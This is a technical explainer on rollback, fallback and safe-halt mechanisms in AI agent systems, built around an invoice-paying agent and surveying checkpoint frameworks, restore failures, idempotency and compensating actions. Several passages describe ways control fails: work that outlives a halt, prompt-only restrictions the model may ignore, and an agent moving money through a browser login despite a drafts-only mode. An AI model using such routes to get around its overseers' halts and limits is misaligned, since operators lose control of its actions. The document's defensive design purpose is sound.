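# Rollback, Fallback and Safe Halting in AI Agent Systems, and the Assumptions They Rest On

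## What rollback, fallback and halting do in an agent system

An AI agent is a software system in which a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, plans a task and carries it out by acting on other software, such as by opening web pages, running code, sending messages or buying goods. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which does not adapt to loosely specified instructions. Because an agent acts on other systems, its mistakes can affect bank accounts, databases and other people's inboxes. Three kinds of mechanism limit the damage. Rollback returns the system to an earlier state or version. Fallback lets it continue in a more restricted or simpler mode. A safe halt stops it so that nothing it started goes on causing harm.

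Rollback, fallback and halting are older than language models, and agent developers have largely borrowed them from earlier software. Whether they still work depends on conditions that earlier software usually met but an agent may not.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent system combines the model with a harness, the software that turns the text into action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, likewise defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

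The core of the harness is a control loop. It sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the record and repeats. Actions go through tools, which are functions the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or submit a payment. Some calls start a sub-agent, a second model with its own loop that works on part of the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats sub-agent calls as a kind of action, alongside function calls and shell commands.

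Memory holds the information the model needs for its next step and, in many systems, notes that outlast the task. Memory is only part of the agent's state, which in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also includes lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials and the conditions under which an agent will act unprompted. A recovery mechanism may have to restore any of these, but may leave some out.

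Other parts of the harness restrict what the agent can do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and separates sandboxing from permissions because they fail separately. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, network addresses and processes the agent's code can reach. Permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which the operator prohibits. An agent inside a sound sandbox can still destroy a file it had no permission to touch. Checkpoints, retries and timeouts belong to another component, the execution runtime. The environment is outside the harness and includes services that other organisations run, such as a bank or a mail provider.

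A module is any part that someone can add or replace: a tool, a skill (a stored procedure for a type of task), a memory store, a sub-agent, or the model. Gertler and colleagues point out that the harness can change between releases, between runs, or during a run when agents edit their own tools.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent takes five steps. It reads the invoice and notes the supplier, the amount and the account number. It asks a person in the accounts department for approval. It then pays through the bank's API, records the payment in the company's ledger, and emails the supplier to say the money is on its way.

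After each step, the runtime saves a checkpoint, a record of selected state from which the run can resume. In this system, a checkpoint holds the conversation with the model, the agent's working notes and its place in the task. These components form the recovery boundary, meaning that restoring a checkpoint restores only them. The bank, the supplier's inbox and the ledger lie outside it. The company could have saved a copy of the ledger with every checkpoint, but a restore would then overwrite anything other staff had entered since the checkpoint.

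The payment, the ledger entry and both messages are external effects, meaning changes outside the recovery boundary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls the moment when a tool call crosses the system's boundary the "action commit". Before then, blocking the call affects only the system itself. Afterwards, the company needs a compensating action, a new action meant to cancel or make up for the earlier one. For a payment, this is a refund request. A successful refund does not erase the payment, so the bank statement shows both.

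The company has also built a fallback mode called "drafts only", in which the agent still reads invoices and prepares payments, ledger entries and emails, but a person checks and releases each draft. A halt command ends the agent's process. Each mechanism has a trigger, the signal or rule that starts it. An invoice for ten times the supplier's usual amount might switch the agent to drafts only, a failed write to the ledger might start a rollback, and a person might press a button to halt the agent.

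### What each mechanism restores and what it leaves running

| Mechanism | What goes on running | What it restores | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback of a run | The same system, from an earlier point in the task | State inside the recovery boundary | Load the checkpoint saved after approval; request a refund |
| Rollback of a version | The system with an earlier module, in all later runs | The module or its settings | Reinstall last month's invoice reader |
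| Fallback | A reduced system | Nothing by itself | Switch to drafts only |
| Safe halt | Nothing that can cause harm | Nothing by itself | End the process, once it is safe to do so |

The first two rows use the same name for very different operations. Rolling back a run concerns one invoice. In Tallam's definition, the runtime returns to a chosen checkpoint and, for every external effect since that checkpoint, executes a compensating action if one exists. Compensating actions are necessary because restoring a checkpoint does not undo the run's effects on the outside world. Chan and colleagues use "rollback" for the compensating part alone, to cover any means of voiding or undoing what an agent did, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent transaction.

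Rolling back a version affects every invoice from now on. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists six items in an agent's configuration: the model, the prompts and policies, the persistent memory, the tools, the control logic and the governance constraints. Rolling back restores an earlier value of one or more of them. Lonkar adds that this cannot reverse external actions either.

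An operator needs to know whether a rollback restores the run or the installed software, because some faults require both. Suppose a company installs a new version of the tool that reads invoices, and the tool mistakes a decimal comma for a thousands separator, so that it reads 1250,00 euros as 125,000. The company has to reinstall the old tool and then start the run again. Restoring the run to its first checkpoint would not help, because that checkpoint already contains the wrong amount. Starting the run again with the new tool would repeat the error. Reinstalling the old tool without restarting the run would prevent the error in later invoices but leave 125,000 in the current run's notes.

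Persistent memory complicates the distinction because it can belong to either side. Lonkar lists it as part of the configuration. *SafeHarness* (2026), a proposed security architecture for agents, includes it in the checkpoints of a run, so that a false entry planted by an attacker does not survive the restore. A company that does neither may restore everything except the memory entries that caused the problem.

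Fallback changes what the agent can do next without undoing what it has already done. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework for agents, gives read-only and search-only operation as examples. A hospital's agent that tries to access the wrong patients' records, for instance, can no longer make new queries but can still summarise the charts it may lawfully see. Unlike a halt, this lets some of the work continue. Restricting the agent to writing drafts works the same way. Switching modes doesn't correct a wrong payment the agent has already made, so designers combine the mechanisms. When *SafeHarness* confirms an attack, it restores the latest checkpoint and also withdraws a class of tools.

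Fallback also needs an alternative to switch to. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this requirement to distinguish fallback from stopping. The system should choose an alternative that is currently valid if there is one, and pause while there is none. A pause keeps the run's state so that it can continue later, whereas a halt ends the run permanently.

Halting an agent safely is harder than ending its process, because the agent must stop in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the system can remain, without further action, and cause no harm. The invoice agent is in a safe state while it waits for approval, because no money has moved. Halting between the payment and the ledger entry is unsafe, because the books would show a paid invoice as unpaid and a clerk might pay it again. Khan and colleagues suggest that operators commit to a maximum time to halt, and give 200 milliseconds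 as an illustration for a hospital agent. It is useful to know how fast an agent stops, but a fast halt between the payment and the ledger entry still leaves the payment unrecorded.

An agent can halt safely without finishing its task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completion from safe termination, in which the agent ends the run by abstaining or by handing the matter to someone else, as its specification allows. For example, an invoice agent that stops before paying and tells the accounts department has terminated safely, even though it failed at its task.

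### Recovery assumptions

A recovery assumption is a condition that must be true for a rollback, fallback or halt to work as intended. Wang and colleagues write that established reliability methods "work precisely where their assumptions hold for the agent". The invoice agent relies on many such assumptions, but one example for each mechanism is enough to illustrate them.

The agent's rollback assumes that the bank will act on a refund request for any payment the agent can make. Suppose the bank does so for ordinary transfers but not for instant ones. Rollback then works until the agent makes an instant transfer, when the checkpoint still loads without error and the refund request goes out, but the money does not come back.

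The drafts-only mode rests on the assumption that the agent can move money only with the permission that the mode withdraws. If the agent also has a login for the bank's website and a tool that operates a browser, it can still move money that way. Gertler and colleagues distinguish instructions, which the model reads and may or may not follow, from permission rules, which software enforces outside the model's discretion. If the drafts-only mode is just a sentence in the prompt, it also rests on the assumption that the model will obey that sentence.

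Halting an agent by stopping its process relies on the assumption that everything the agent started will stop too. This assumption fails if the agent has scheduled a bank payment for Friday or started a sub-agent on another machine, because both continue after the process stops.

Each mechanism depends on an assumption about something outside its code, so the code that loads a checkpoint can be free of faults while its assumption is false. Reading the code will not reveal the assumption, because it concerns the bank, the agent's full set of tools, or where the agent's work is running. Different people know these facts, and some of them work outside the company. An assumption can become false without any change to the agent, as when the bank stops accepting refund requests. A change to the agent can also make it false, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) lists among the dangers of a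 careless upgrade a system that can no longer roll back, fall back or safely interrupt its work "under existing recovery assumptions".

### How agents differ from ordinary software

An ordinary payment script also depends on refund requests and on the reach of its halt command, but its programmer can list everything it will do. Five lines of code produce the same five effects every time, so the programmer can write a compensating action for each and check where it applies. An agent chooses its actions as it runs. Given an invoice with two account numbers, the invoice agent might write to the supplier for clarification, split the payment, or look up last year's transfer, even though nobody decided in advance that it would. Its designers can restrict its tools. If they also fix the order of the five steps in code and leave only the reading and wording to the model, the agent is close to being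 a script. The more freedom an agent has, the less complete any list of its effects made in advance will be.

The agent may also choose differently the second time, which undermines a common protection against paying twice. Conventional systems attach an identifier called an idempotency key to a request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. This works only if the repeat carries the same key. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent's model generates the request from scratch each time, so a retry may differ in content or form and a key derived from the original may no longer match. *ACRFence* (2026), which deals with attacks on restored agents, finds the same weakness in older methods of recording and replaying a program's effects, because they assume that the caller behaves identically after a restore.

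Some of an agent's state is correct only if its content is true. A checksum can confirm that the note "new account number, verified with supplier" is unchanged since the agent saved it, but not that anyone verified the number. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the ways agents give old problems a new form. It matters for rollback because restoring a checkpoint also restores any false beliefs saved in it.

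Finally, agents act on services that their operators do not own. Much ordinary software does too, and database engineers have long had to deal with this, but an agent with an email account, a browser and a bank login can reach many such services in a single task, each with its own rules about what a customer may take back. Ding and colleagues keep payments, messages and similar commitments out of the agent's internal state because the agent no longer fully owns them once it has made them. Tallam would have the operator sort actions in advance by whether it can compensate them fully, partly or not at all, and would require explicit authorisation for the last group. For the invoice agent, that group includes at least the email to the supplier.

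## Restoring a run from a checkpoint

Restoring a run returns everything inside the recovery boundary to its state at the checkpoint, while everything outside stays as it is or starts afresh. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve checkpoint systems for agents and found the boundary drawn around the framework's own record of the run, the files the agent works on, or the whole sandbox.

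### Three recovery boundaries

LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, saves only its own record of the run. It represents a task as a graph whose nodes are operations such as model calls and tool calls, and it executes the graph in rounds called supersteps. After each round, it saves a snapshot under the run's identifier. The snapshot holds the messages and intermediate results so far and the nodes due next. To restore a run, the application gives the identifier and picks the latest snapshot or an earlier one. LangGraph then executes every later node again, including the model calls and tool calls. If the invoice agent ran on LangGraph with one node for each of its five steps, restoring the snapshot taken after approval would repeat the payment, the ledger entry and the email.

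CrewAI, which coordinates several agents with different roles, also saves framework state, but by default only when a task finishes. Developers can make it save more often, for instance after every model call. Its checkpoint contains the inputs, the progress and outputs of each task, and the agents' memory. After a restore, CrewAI skips the tasks the checkpoint records as complete. If a developer keeps the default setting and defines the whole invoice as one task, a crash just after the payment would send the agent back to reading the invoice.

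Neither framework saves the agent's files or the programs it has started. A restored agent may therefore have a record of writing a file that no longer exists, or find a file that isn't in its record.

Hermes and Cline checkpoint files in a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves a folder before it writes to a file there or runs a command that it recognises as destructive, at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation. By default it keeps 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out any file larger than 10 MB. On a rollback, Hermes restores the files from the chosen checkpoint but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so a user who goes back five checkpoints can end up with files much older than the conversation.

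Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, saves the workspace after each file change or terminal command and links every checkpoint to a position in the task's history. The user can restore the files, the history or both. Neither agent saves the memory of running programs, installed system software or anything outside the chosen workspace.

E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, saves the most state of the five. When the application requests a snapshot, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, copies its files and memory, including running processes, and then resumes it. Restoring the snapshot creates a new sandbox in which a half-finished computation continues from the point where it was copied. The snapshot omits anything the framework stores outside the sandbox. In many systems the control loop runs elsewhere and only sends commands to the sandbox, so the snapshot may not include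 the conversation.

### What a wider boundary gains and costs

How much the missing state matters depends on the task. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, replayed the recorded actions from tasks that agents had already solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each run and compared ways of recovering. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 8% of runs with one agent and 13% with another. Restoring the files as well raised this to between 28% and 42%. On SWE-bench, where an agent repairs bugs in software projects, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time. The results differ because command-line tasks often depend on a program running in the background, such as a server the agent started earlier, whereas a bug repair counts as correct if the final patch is right.

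A replayed agent cannot notice that something is missing and fix it, so these figures might exaggerate the problem. In a smaller test on 50 command-line tasks, the researchers also let a live model continue after the restore, but it did not fully make up for the lost state. When only the conversation was restored, success rose from 6% under replay to 28% with the live model. When the files were restored too, success fell from 48% to 34%, because the model's attempts at repair sometimes disrupted the run further.

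Saving everything after every turn avoids these failures but can slow the run considerably. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, full checkpoints competed for the disk and made command-line tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Starting over after the crash was faster, taking at most 1.52 times as long as normal.

Crab, a checkpointing system that sits between the agent and its model, saves only what has changed. When the agent sends its next request to the model, Crab treats the previous turn as finished and checks which files and running processes differ from the last checkpoint. It then saves files, processes, both or nothing while the model generates its reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab withholds it until the checkpoint is complete. Over 75% of turns left nothing to save. Crab recovered every task correctly and took at most 1.9% longer than a run without crashes or checkpoints. Its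 change detector missed nothing in 2,063 hand-labelled turns.

Other systems reduce the work each checkpoint takes. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that search for a solution by trying one path, backing up and trying another. Dong, Du and colleagues found that an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox records only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top, then restores by switching to an earlier stack of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and clones it on restore. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds of work, which fits into the time the agent spends waiting for its model, and a restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same bug-repair workload, a self-hosted E2B needed 1,072 milliseconds to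 save and 425 to restore.

DeltaBox restores files and process memory together, and lets the agent act only after both are in place. Restoring only the files would leave the running process holding contents that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the process would leave it working on files that had changed since the checkpoint. *Planarian* (2026) describes a newer runtime that also saves processes and files, with a container as its boundary.

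Restoring the sandbox, however quickly or completely, does not reverse anything at the bank, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge for DeltaBox. Crab can even cause a payment to be made twice. When the agent runs outside the sandbox, Crab logs each command before passing it on, and if the sandbox crashes before the command finishes, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again. This is harmless for an interrupted compilation, but if the command had already paid an invoice when the sandbox crashed, the company would pay again, and the agent would see only one successful command.

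### When the agent asks to go back

So far, a crash or an operator has started the restore. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent request one, using a rollback tool with a single field for its reason. A reviewer, the same language model under different instructions, then reads the run so far and may decline. If it agrees, further model calls choose the checkpoint by first narrowing the search to a stretch of the run that probably contains the mistake, then looking for the latest state in which the obstacle is absent. In the full method, the reviewer also inspects the run every four to eight steps, whether or not the agent has asked.

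On 271 simulated science tasks from the ScienceWorld benchmark, an agent using the model DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.89% without any recovery and 73.43% when only its own requests triggered reviews. Adding scheduled reviews raised this to 76.75%, or about nine more tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, the corresponding figures were 70.11%, 73.43% and 79.70%.

Most of the requests that reached the reviewer did not lead to a rollback. With DeepSeek-V3, the request-only version averaged 3.68 reviews but 0.86 rollbacks per task, and the other two models showed a similar gap. It is unknown whether the reviewer was right to decline the rest. An agent's request is therefore a useful warning but a poor trigger on its own, because the reviewer often declines its requests and the agent cannot ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

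Wu, Chang and colleagues estimated how much time such a tool might save by replacing the agent's own clean-up work with a restore in two recorded runs. This shortened one run from 434 to 307 seconds and the other by only 3%. No live agent had to decide when to go back, so the estimates apply to an agent that always picks the right moment.

Yu and colleagues' method deliberately exempts one component from rollback, a memory of lessons from the abandoned attempt. The instructions for writing it require each failure to be recorded with its conditions, because a note saying only that something does not work would discourage the agent from trying it anywhere. They also forbid claims about the present, on the grounds that the rollback has undone the state they describe. That reasoning holds in a simulated laboratory but fails for the invoice agent, because "Payment sent" is still true after a restore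 and is what the agent most needs to know.

### Why a correct restore can be unsafe

Every restore mixes states from different times. Wu, Li and colleagues express the configuration from which the agent resumes as follows, with slightly simplified notation:

X̂ = ( {sᵢ : i ∈ K} ⊕ {ρⱼ : j ∉ K}, W(tᵣ) )

K is the set of components that the checkpoint covers (the recovery boundary), and sᵢ is the saved state of component i. Every other internal component j comes out of the recovery in some state ρⱼ, which may be its current state, an earlier one or a reconstruction. The sign ⊕ combines these states into one system, and W(tᵣ) is the outside world at the time of the restore, tᵣ. The agent therefore resumes with its saved components as they were at the checkpoint, its other components in whatever state the recovery leaves them, and the outside world as it is at the restore.

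Suppose the invoice agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, just after approval, and the runtime restores it at 10:20. The conversation, the notes and the agent's place in the task date from 10:00. The checkpoint doesn't include the agent's working folder, so the folder dates from 10:20, or from the start of the run if the runtime had to rebuild it. The bank, the ledger and the inboxes are as they stand at 10:20. The agent may never have been in this combination of states.

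The runtime can load every saved component without error and still break the connections between them. Wu, Li and colleagues use the term "execution continuity" for what must survive a restore. The facts that the agent carries across, such as "approved", "checked" or "not yet paid", must fit a history that could have happened without the restore. Wu, Li and colleagues identify five conditions under which continuity fails, each of which can arise by accident.

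First, a restore can go wrong because the checkpoint omits part of the system's internal state. For example, an invoice agent corrects an account number in a payment file, checks the file and notes that the check succeeded. The checkpoint covers the notes but not the folder containing the file. After a crash, the runtime rebuilds the folder from the original invoice, which has the wrong number. The restored notes still include the successful check, so the agent pays into the wrong account. An omitted component can also be newer than the restored state. For instance, a program that keeps running through the restore may hold results from steps that the restored conversation has not reached.

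Extending the checkpoint to the folder helps only if it captures the folder and the notes at the same point. Otherwise the saved states may be inconsistent with each other, which is the second condition. For example, the checkpoint might contain the notes from after the check and the file from before the correction. Each would be a faithful copy, but the notes would describe the result of a correction that the file does not contain. Wu, Li and colleagues define the condition as one saved state reflecting an event while another lacks something that had to happen first.

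External facts can also change while the checkpoint stays the same. Suppose the accounts department withdraws its approval at 10:10 because the goods arrived damaged. The restore at 10:20 brings back the note "approved", which was true when the runtime saved it. Wu, Li and colleagues express this with a compatibility function Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the assumptions in saved state s hold in outside world W and 0 otherwise. Here Γ is 1 at 10:00 and 0 at 10:20.

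A replayed run can end differently even if nothing outside it has changed. Suppose an invoice shows two account numbers. The agent chooses the one that matches the contract, and a person approves the invoice. A fault then sends the run back to before the choice, and this time the agent picks the other number. If the approval is stored in a separate system that records only the text "invoice 4471 approved", the agent can use it for a payment that nobody approved. Repeated restores also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that flags a suspicious invoice in nine readings out of ten will probably let it through eventually if crashes keep making it read the invoice again.

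The fifth condition is an external effect that the checkpoint does not record. Suppose the agent pays an approved invoice and the process crashes before the next checkpoint. The restored agent has the approved invoice but no record of the payment, so it pays again. Even if it does not pay twice, it may have lost the bank's reference for the first payment, which it would need to request a refund.

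### How often the five conditions occur

Wu, Li and colleagues tested LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B on 347 tasks each, for a total of 1,735 executions, all using DeepSeek-v4. The tasks included 241 from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, where agents operate a computer, query databases and act in a simulated household. For each recorded execution, or trace, the researchers chose one checkpoint at random, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and reran the relevant later steps. They repeated those steps three times to check whether the outcome changed on replay.

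AI agents reconstructed what each step depended on, proposed possible failures and checked them against the actual restore. The researchers then inspected all the cases by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real and that the pipeline had missed almost none. The table gives the share of each framework's 347 executions in which each condition occurred, calculated from the researchers' counts.

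| Framework | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved states | Changed external state | Different outcome on replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
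| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The first two columns follow from the boundaries. LangGraph and CrewAI save one kind of state at one moment, so their checkpoints are consistent but incomplete. Hermes and Cline also save files, which creates a second record that can disagree with the first. E2B copies files and memory together and shows neither problem. Its good result is partly due to the test set-up, because E2B has no checkpoint schedule of its own and the researchers had it save after every completed tool call. If a developer took a snapshot only once an hour, the agent would have far more work to repeat.

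CrewAI's zero for changed external state is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to checkpoints being taken at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on anything external. But elsewhere they say CrewAI saves checkpoints when a task is complete. If the second description is right, their explanation is wrong, and the zero may be weak evidence about longer workflows.

The overall rates depend on a broad definition of "security-relevant", which covers any state or output that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. A replay that reaches an equally good answer by another route may therefore count as a failure. The 67.7% figure measures how often a restored agent departs from its first run in a way that could matter, not how often the task goes wrong or someone is harmed. The 67.2% for missing state has the same limitation, but Wu, Chang and colleagues provide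 a separate check with crash tests that counted wrong final results. They found many on command-line tasks and none on bug repairs when the restore covered conversation and files.

Forgotten effects appear rare, at 2.3%, because few of the tasks make a lasting change through an outside service. Most involve local files, databases or a simulated house. The invoice agent makes a payment and sends an email in every run, so it is much more exposed than this average suggests. The survey in *ACRFence* lists reported faults in twelve agent frameworks, including LangGraph tools that run again when a run resumes and CrewAI emails that are sent twice. None of the twelve ensured that each tool call takes effect exactly once. These reports don't establish how often duplicates happen, but they show that duplicates also occur outside laboratory tests.

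### Recording the payment before or after making it

Saving a checkpoint as close to the payment as possible does not reliably prevent forgotten effects. Wu, Li and colleagues tested this with 96 workflows, each built around one lasting external action: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources. They made two versions of each workflow, one that recorded the action as complete after carrying it out and one that recorded it beforehand. They injected a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint and counted the recovery as failed if it repeated an action that had happened or skipped one that had not. Recovery failed in 90 of the 96 workflows when completion was recorded after the action, and in 93 when it was recorded before.

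These rates apply to crashes at the worst possible moment, because the researchers timed every crash to happen then. The rates don't measure how often a real system crashes at that moment. The experiment shows that changing the order replaces one error with another.

If the agent pays an invoice before recording the payment in the checkpoint, a crash between the two steps leaves the invoice marked unpaid, so the restored agent pays it again. If it records the payment first, a crash before it pays leaves the invoice marked paid although no money has moved. The restored agent then goes on to the ledger entry and the email, and the supplier waits for a payment that the company believes it has made.

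The checkpoint and the payment are in separate systems, and no single operation changes both. If the "pay, then record" version crashes and the checkpoint shows an invoice as unpaid, the process may have died before the bank received the request or after the bank carried it out. The restored state is the same in both cases, but the right next step is different. Adding a note such as "about to pay" narrows the uncertainty to a particular invoice but doesn't resolve it. Saving faster shortens the interval in which a crash does damage but doesn't eliminate it. *ACRFence* identifies this as a form of the output commit problem, long known in fault-tolerant computing research. The missing information is at the bank, so any complete remedy has to involve the bank or a reliable record of its answers.

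A company without such a remedy must choose whether to risk skipping an action or repeating it. An unpaid supplier will probably send a reminder, but one who has been paid twice may keep quiet, so it may be better to record a payment before sending it. For a warning that a machine is overheating, sending it twice is clearly better than not sending it.

### What each remedy repairs

An idempotency key prevents the second payment as long as the restored agent sends the same key again. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore generate the key from the invoice number, and the runtime should save it in the checkpoint before the agent pays. The bank then answers a repeated request with the original result. With this protection, the company should pay first and record the payment afterwards, because a repeated request is harmless.

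*ACRFence* describes a test of what happens when the model writes the key instead. A coding agent made transfers through a simulated bank that rejected repeated keys. After each of ten restores to a checkpoint just before the transfer, the agent generated a new key and the bank accepted a second payment. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. Ten trials with one model are few, but the duplicate payments do not depend on a rare event. Setting the model to its least random mode does not reliably prevent them, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change the text it generates.

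Code that builds keys must distinguish a retry from a new payment. If the company pays one invoice in two instalments, each needs its own key, or the bank will treat the second as a duplicate. A key also doesn't stop a payment whose approval has been withdrawn or whose account number is wrong. It doesn't help if the agent skips a payment because the checkpoint wrongly records it as paid, and it works only if the service recognises keys.

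Where the service does not, the operator can keep a durable effect record, a log of external actions stored outside the checkpoint so that it survives the restore. ACRFence, a design for such a log, sits between the agent and its tools and records each irreversible call with its arguments and response. After a restore, a separate language model compares every new call with the log. If a new call means the same as a logged one and differs only in details such as a timestamp, ACRFence returns the logged response without calling the tool. If the amount or the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. The log handles forgotten effects, including lost payment references, and catches some of the different choices an agent makes on replay.

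The paper demonstrates the failures but does not implement or test ACRFence, and it acknowledges that the model doing the comparison could misjudge a call. A log also has the ordering problem it is meant to solve. If the logging process dies after the request is sent but before the response arrives, the log contains an attempt with an unknown result.

An agent can settle an unknown result by querying the service. Before it resumes, the invoice agent can search the bank's list of transfers for the invoice number. It should also confirm that the approval still stands and the account number is current. These checks address changes in external state, which keys and logs do not. Wu, Li and colleagues found no general mechanism for such checks in the systems they reviewed, so developers have to write their own.

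A check needs something definite to compare. In their test runs, Wu, Li and colleagues counted 1,357 time-dependent expressions in the agents' state, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. A note reading "use the current supplier list" will silently refer to a different list after a restore. "Use the supplier list of 3 October, version 12" lets the agent notice that version 13 has appeared. Likewise, if an approval names the amount and the account, a restored agent that chooses another account can recognise that it has to ask again.

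Services can enforce some of these checks themselves. Restoring a checkpoint may bring back a single-use approval code that the agent has already used. In the *ACRFence* tests, a service that verified only the code's signature accepted it again on both attempts, while one that kept a list of used codes rejected every reuse.

All these remedies assume that the framework's resume function works as documented. Recovery systems such as Crab build on that function without specifying or measuring it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) proposes a machine-checked contract for it.

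For the invoice agent, the payment is easier to handle than the email to the supplier, because a bank can recognise a key and answer a query. The system receiving the email may do neither, so the best available check is for the restored agent to look in its own sent folder before it emails the supplier again.

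## Undoing actions in the outside world

Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse a payment or unsend an email, so the agent needs compensating actions. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise such actions, and most proposals for agents build on their scheme.

### The saga pattern

A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all. To ensure this, the database reserves the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that runs for hours delays every short one that needs the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, with a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each Tᵢ. They called such a sequence a saga. The database guarantees that it either finishes,

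T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it fails after step j, runs the compensating transactions in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Each step of a saga releases its records as soon as it finishes. Other transactions no longer have to wait, but they may use a result that the saga later cancels.

The invoice agent's task can be written as a saga of five steps.

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | None needed |
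| 2. Obtain approval | Withdraw the approval |
| 3. Pay | Request a refund |
| 4. Record the payment in the ledger | Add a reversing entry |
| 5. Email the supplier | Send a correction |

If the ledger rejects the entry in step 4, the agent requests a refund and then withdraws the approval. It works backwards because a later step may rely on an earlier one. For instance, the bank might require the approval number with the refund request, so the approval must stay valid until the refund goes through.

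The bank may refuse the refund. A saga inside one database can repeat a compensating transaction until it succeeds, but a bank's refusal may be final. If the agent kept undoing earlier steps, it would make matters worse by withdrawing the approval for a payment that still stands. It should either stop and tell the accounts department, or go forwards by recording the payment and asking the supplier to credit it against the next invoice.

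A failure in step 5 is harder to handle. If the mail server rejects the supplier's address, a strict saga reverses the ledger entry and then requests the refund. If the refund is refused, the supplier still has the money but the books no longer show the payment. A sensible designer would not cancel a valid payment over an undelivered email, and would have a person deal with the email instead.

No compensating action can remove an email that the supplier has read. The best protection is to send it last, so that no later step can fail and force the agent to take it back. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) likewise recommends putting irreversible steps late in an agent's work. This does not help if the mistake is discovered after the run. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) deals with transactions that looked correct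 to the system when they finished but turned out to be wrong for reasons outside it. If the accounts department learns a week later that the goods never arrived, every step of the saga has already succeeded, so no error will trigger the compensating actions and a person has to start them.

### Classes of reversibility

Tallam advises sorting actions in advance by how far the operator can compensate for them. Zhai and colleagues propose four classes, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five in *Can You Undo It?*

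| After the action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside has changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| A further action leads to an acceptable state | Compensable | R2, compensable, at a limited and knowable cost |
| Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover |
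| Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Irreversible, including when the cost is prohibitive | R4, irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that only read. The word usually also covers actions that change something but have the same result however often the agent repeats them, such as setting a switch to "on".

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each class. The agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It needs approval or an agreed budget for R2 actions, and approval every time for R3 actions. It may never take an R4 action on its own authority.

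The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Each classification is reasonable for some emails. A correction is enough if the agent announced a payment of 1,250 euros that it has since cancelled, but not if it sent the supplier another company's bank details. The class therefore depends on the message's content as well as the tool.

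Zhai and colleagues developed their classes of actions for cases where users change their instructions during a run. They prove that if an action already taken conflicts with the new instructions, the agent cannot avoid a cost when the action is compensable, and cannot fully satisfy the instructions when it is irreversible. These limits also apply to better models, which cannot unsend an email either. As they acknowledge, the proof follows from their definitions. Its usefulness in practice depends on whether someone has classified the actions correctly.

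They also define a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts the tools an agent has, not how often it uses them. If two of an agent's five tools are idempotent or reversible, the formula predicts an average of at least 60 such actions in 100 steps. But an invoice agent with those tools that spends 95 of the steps reading documents takes at most five.

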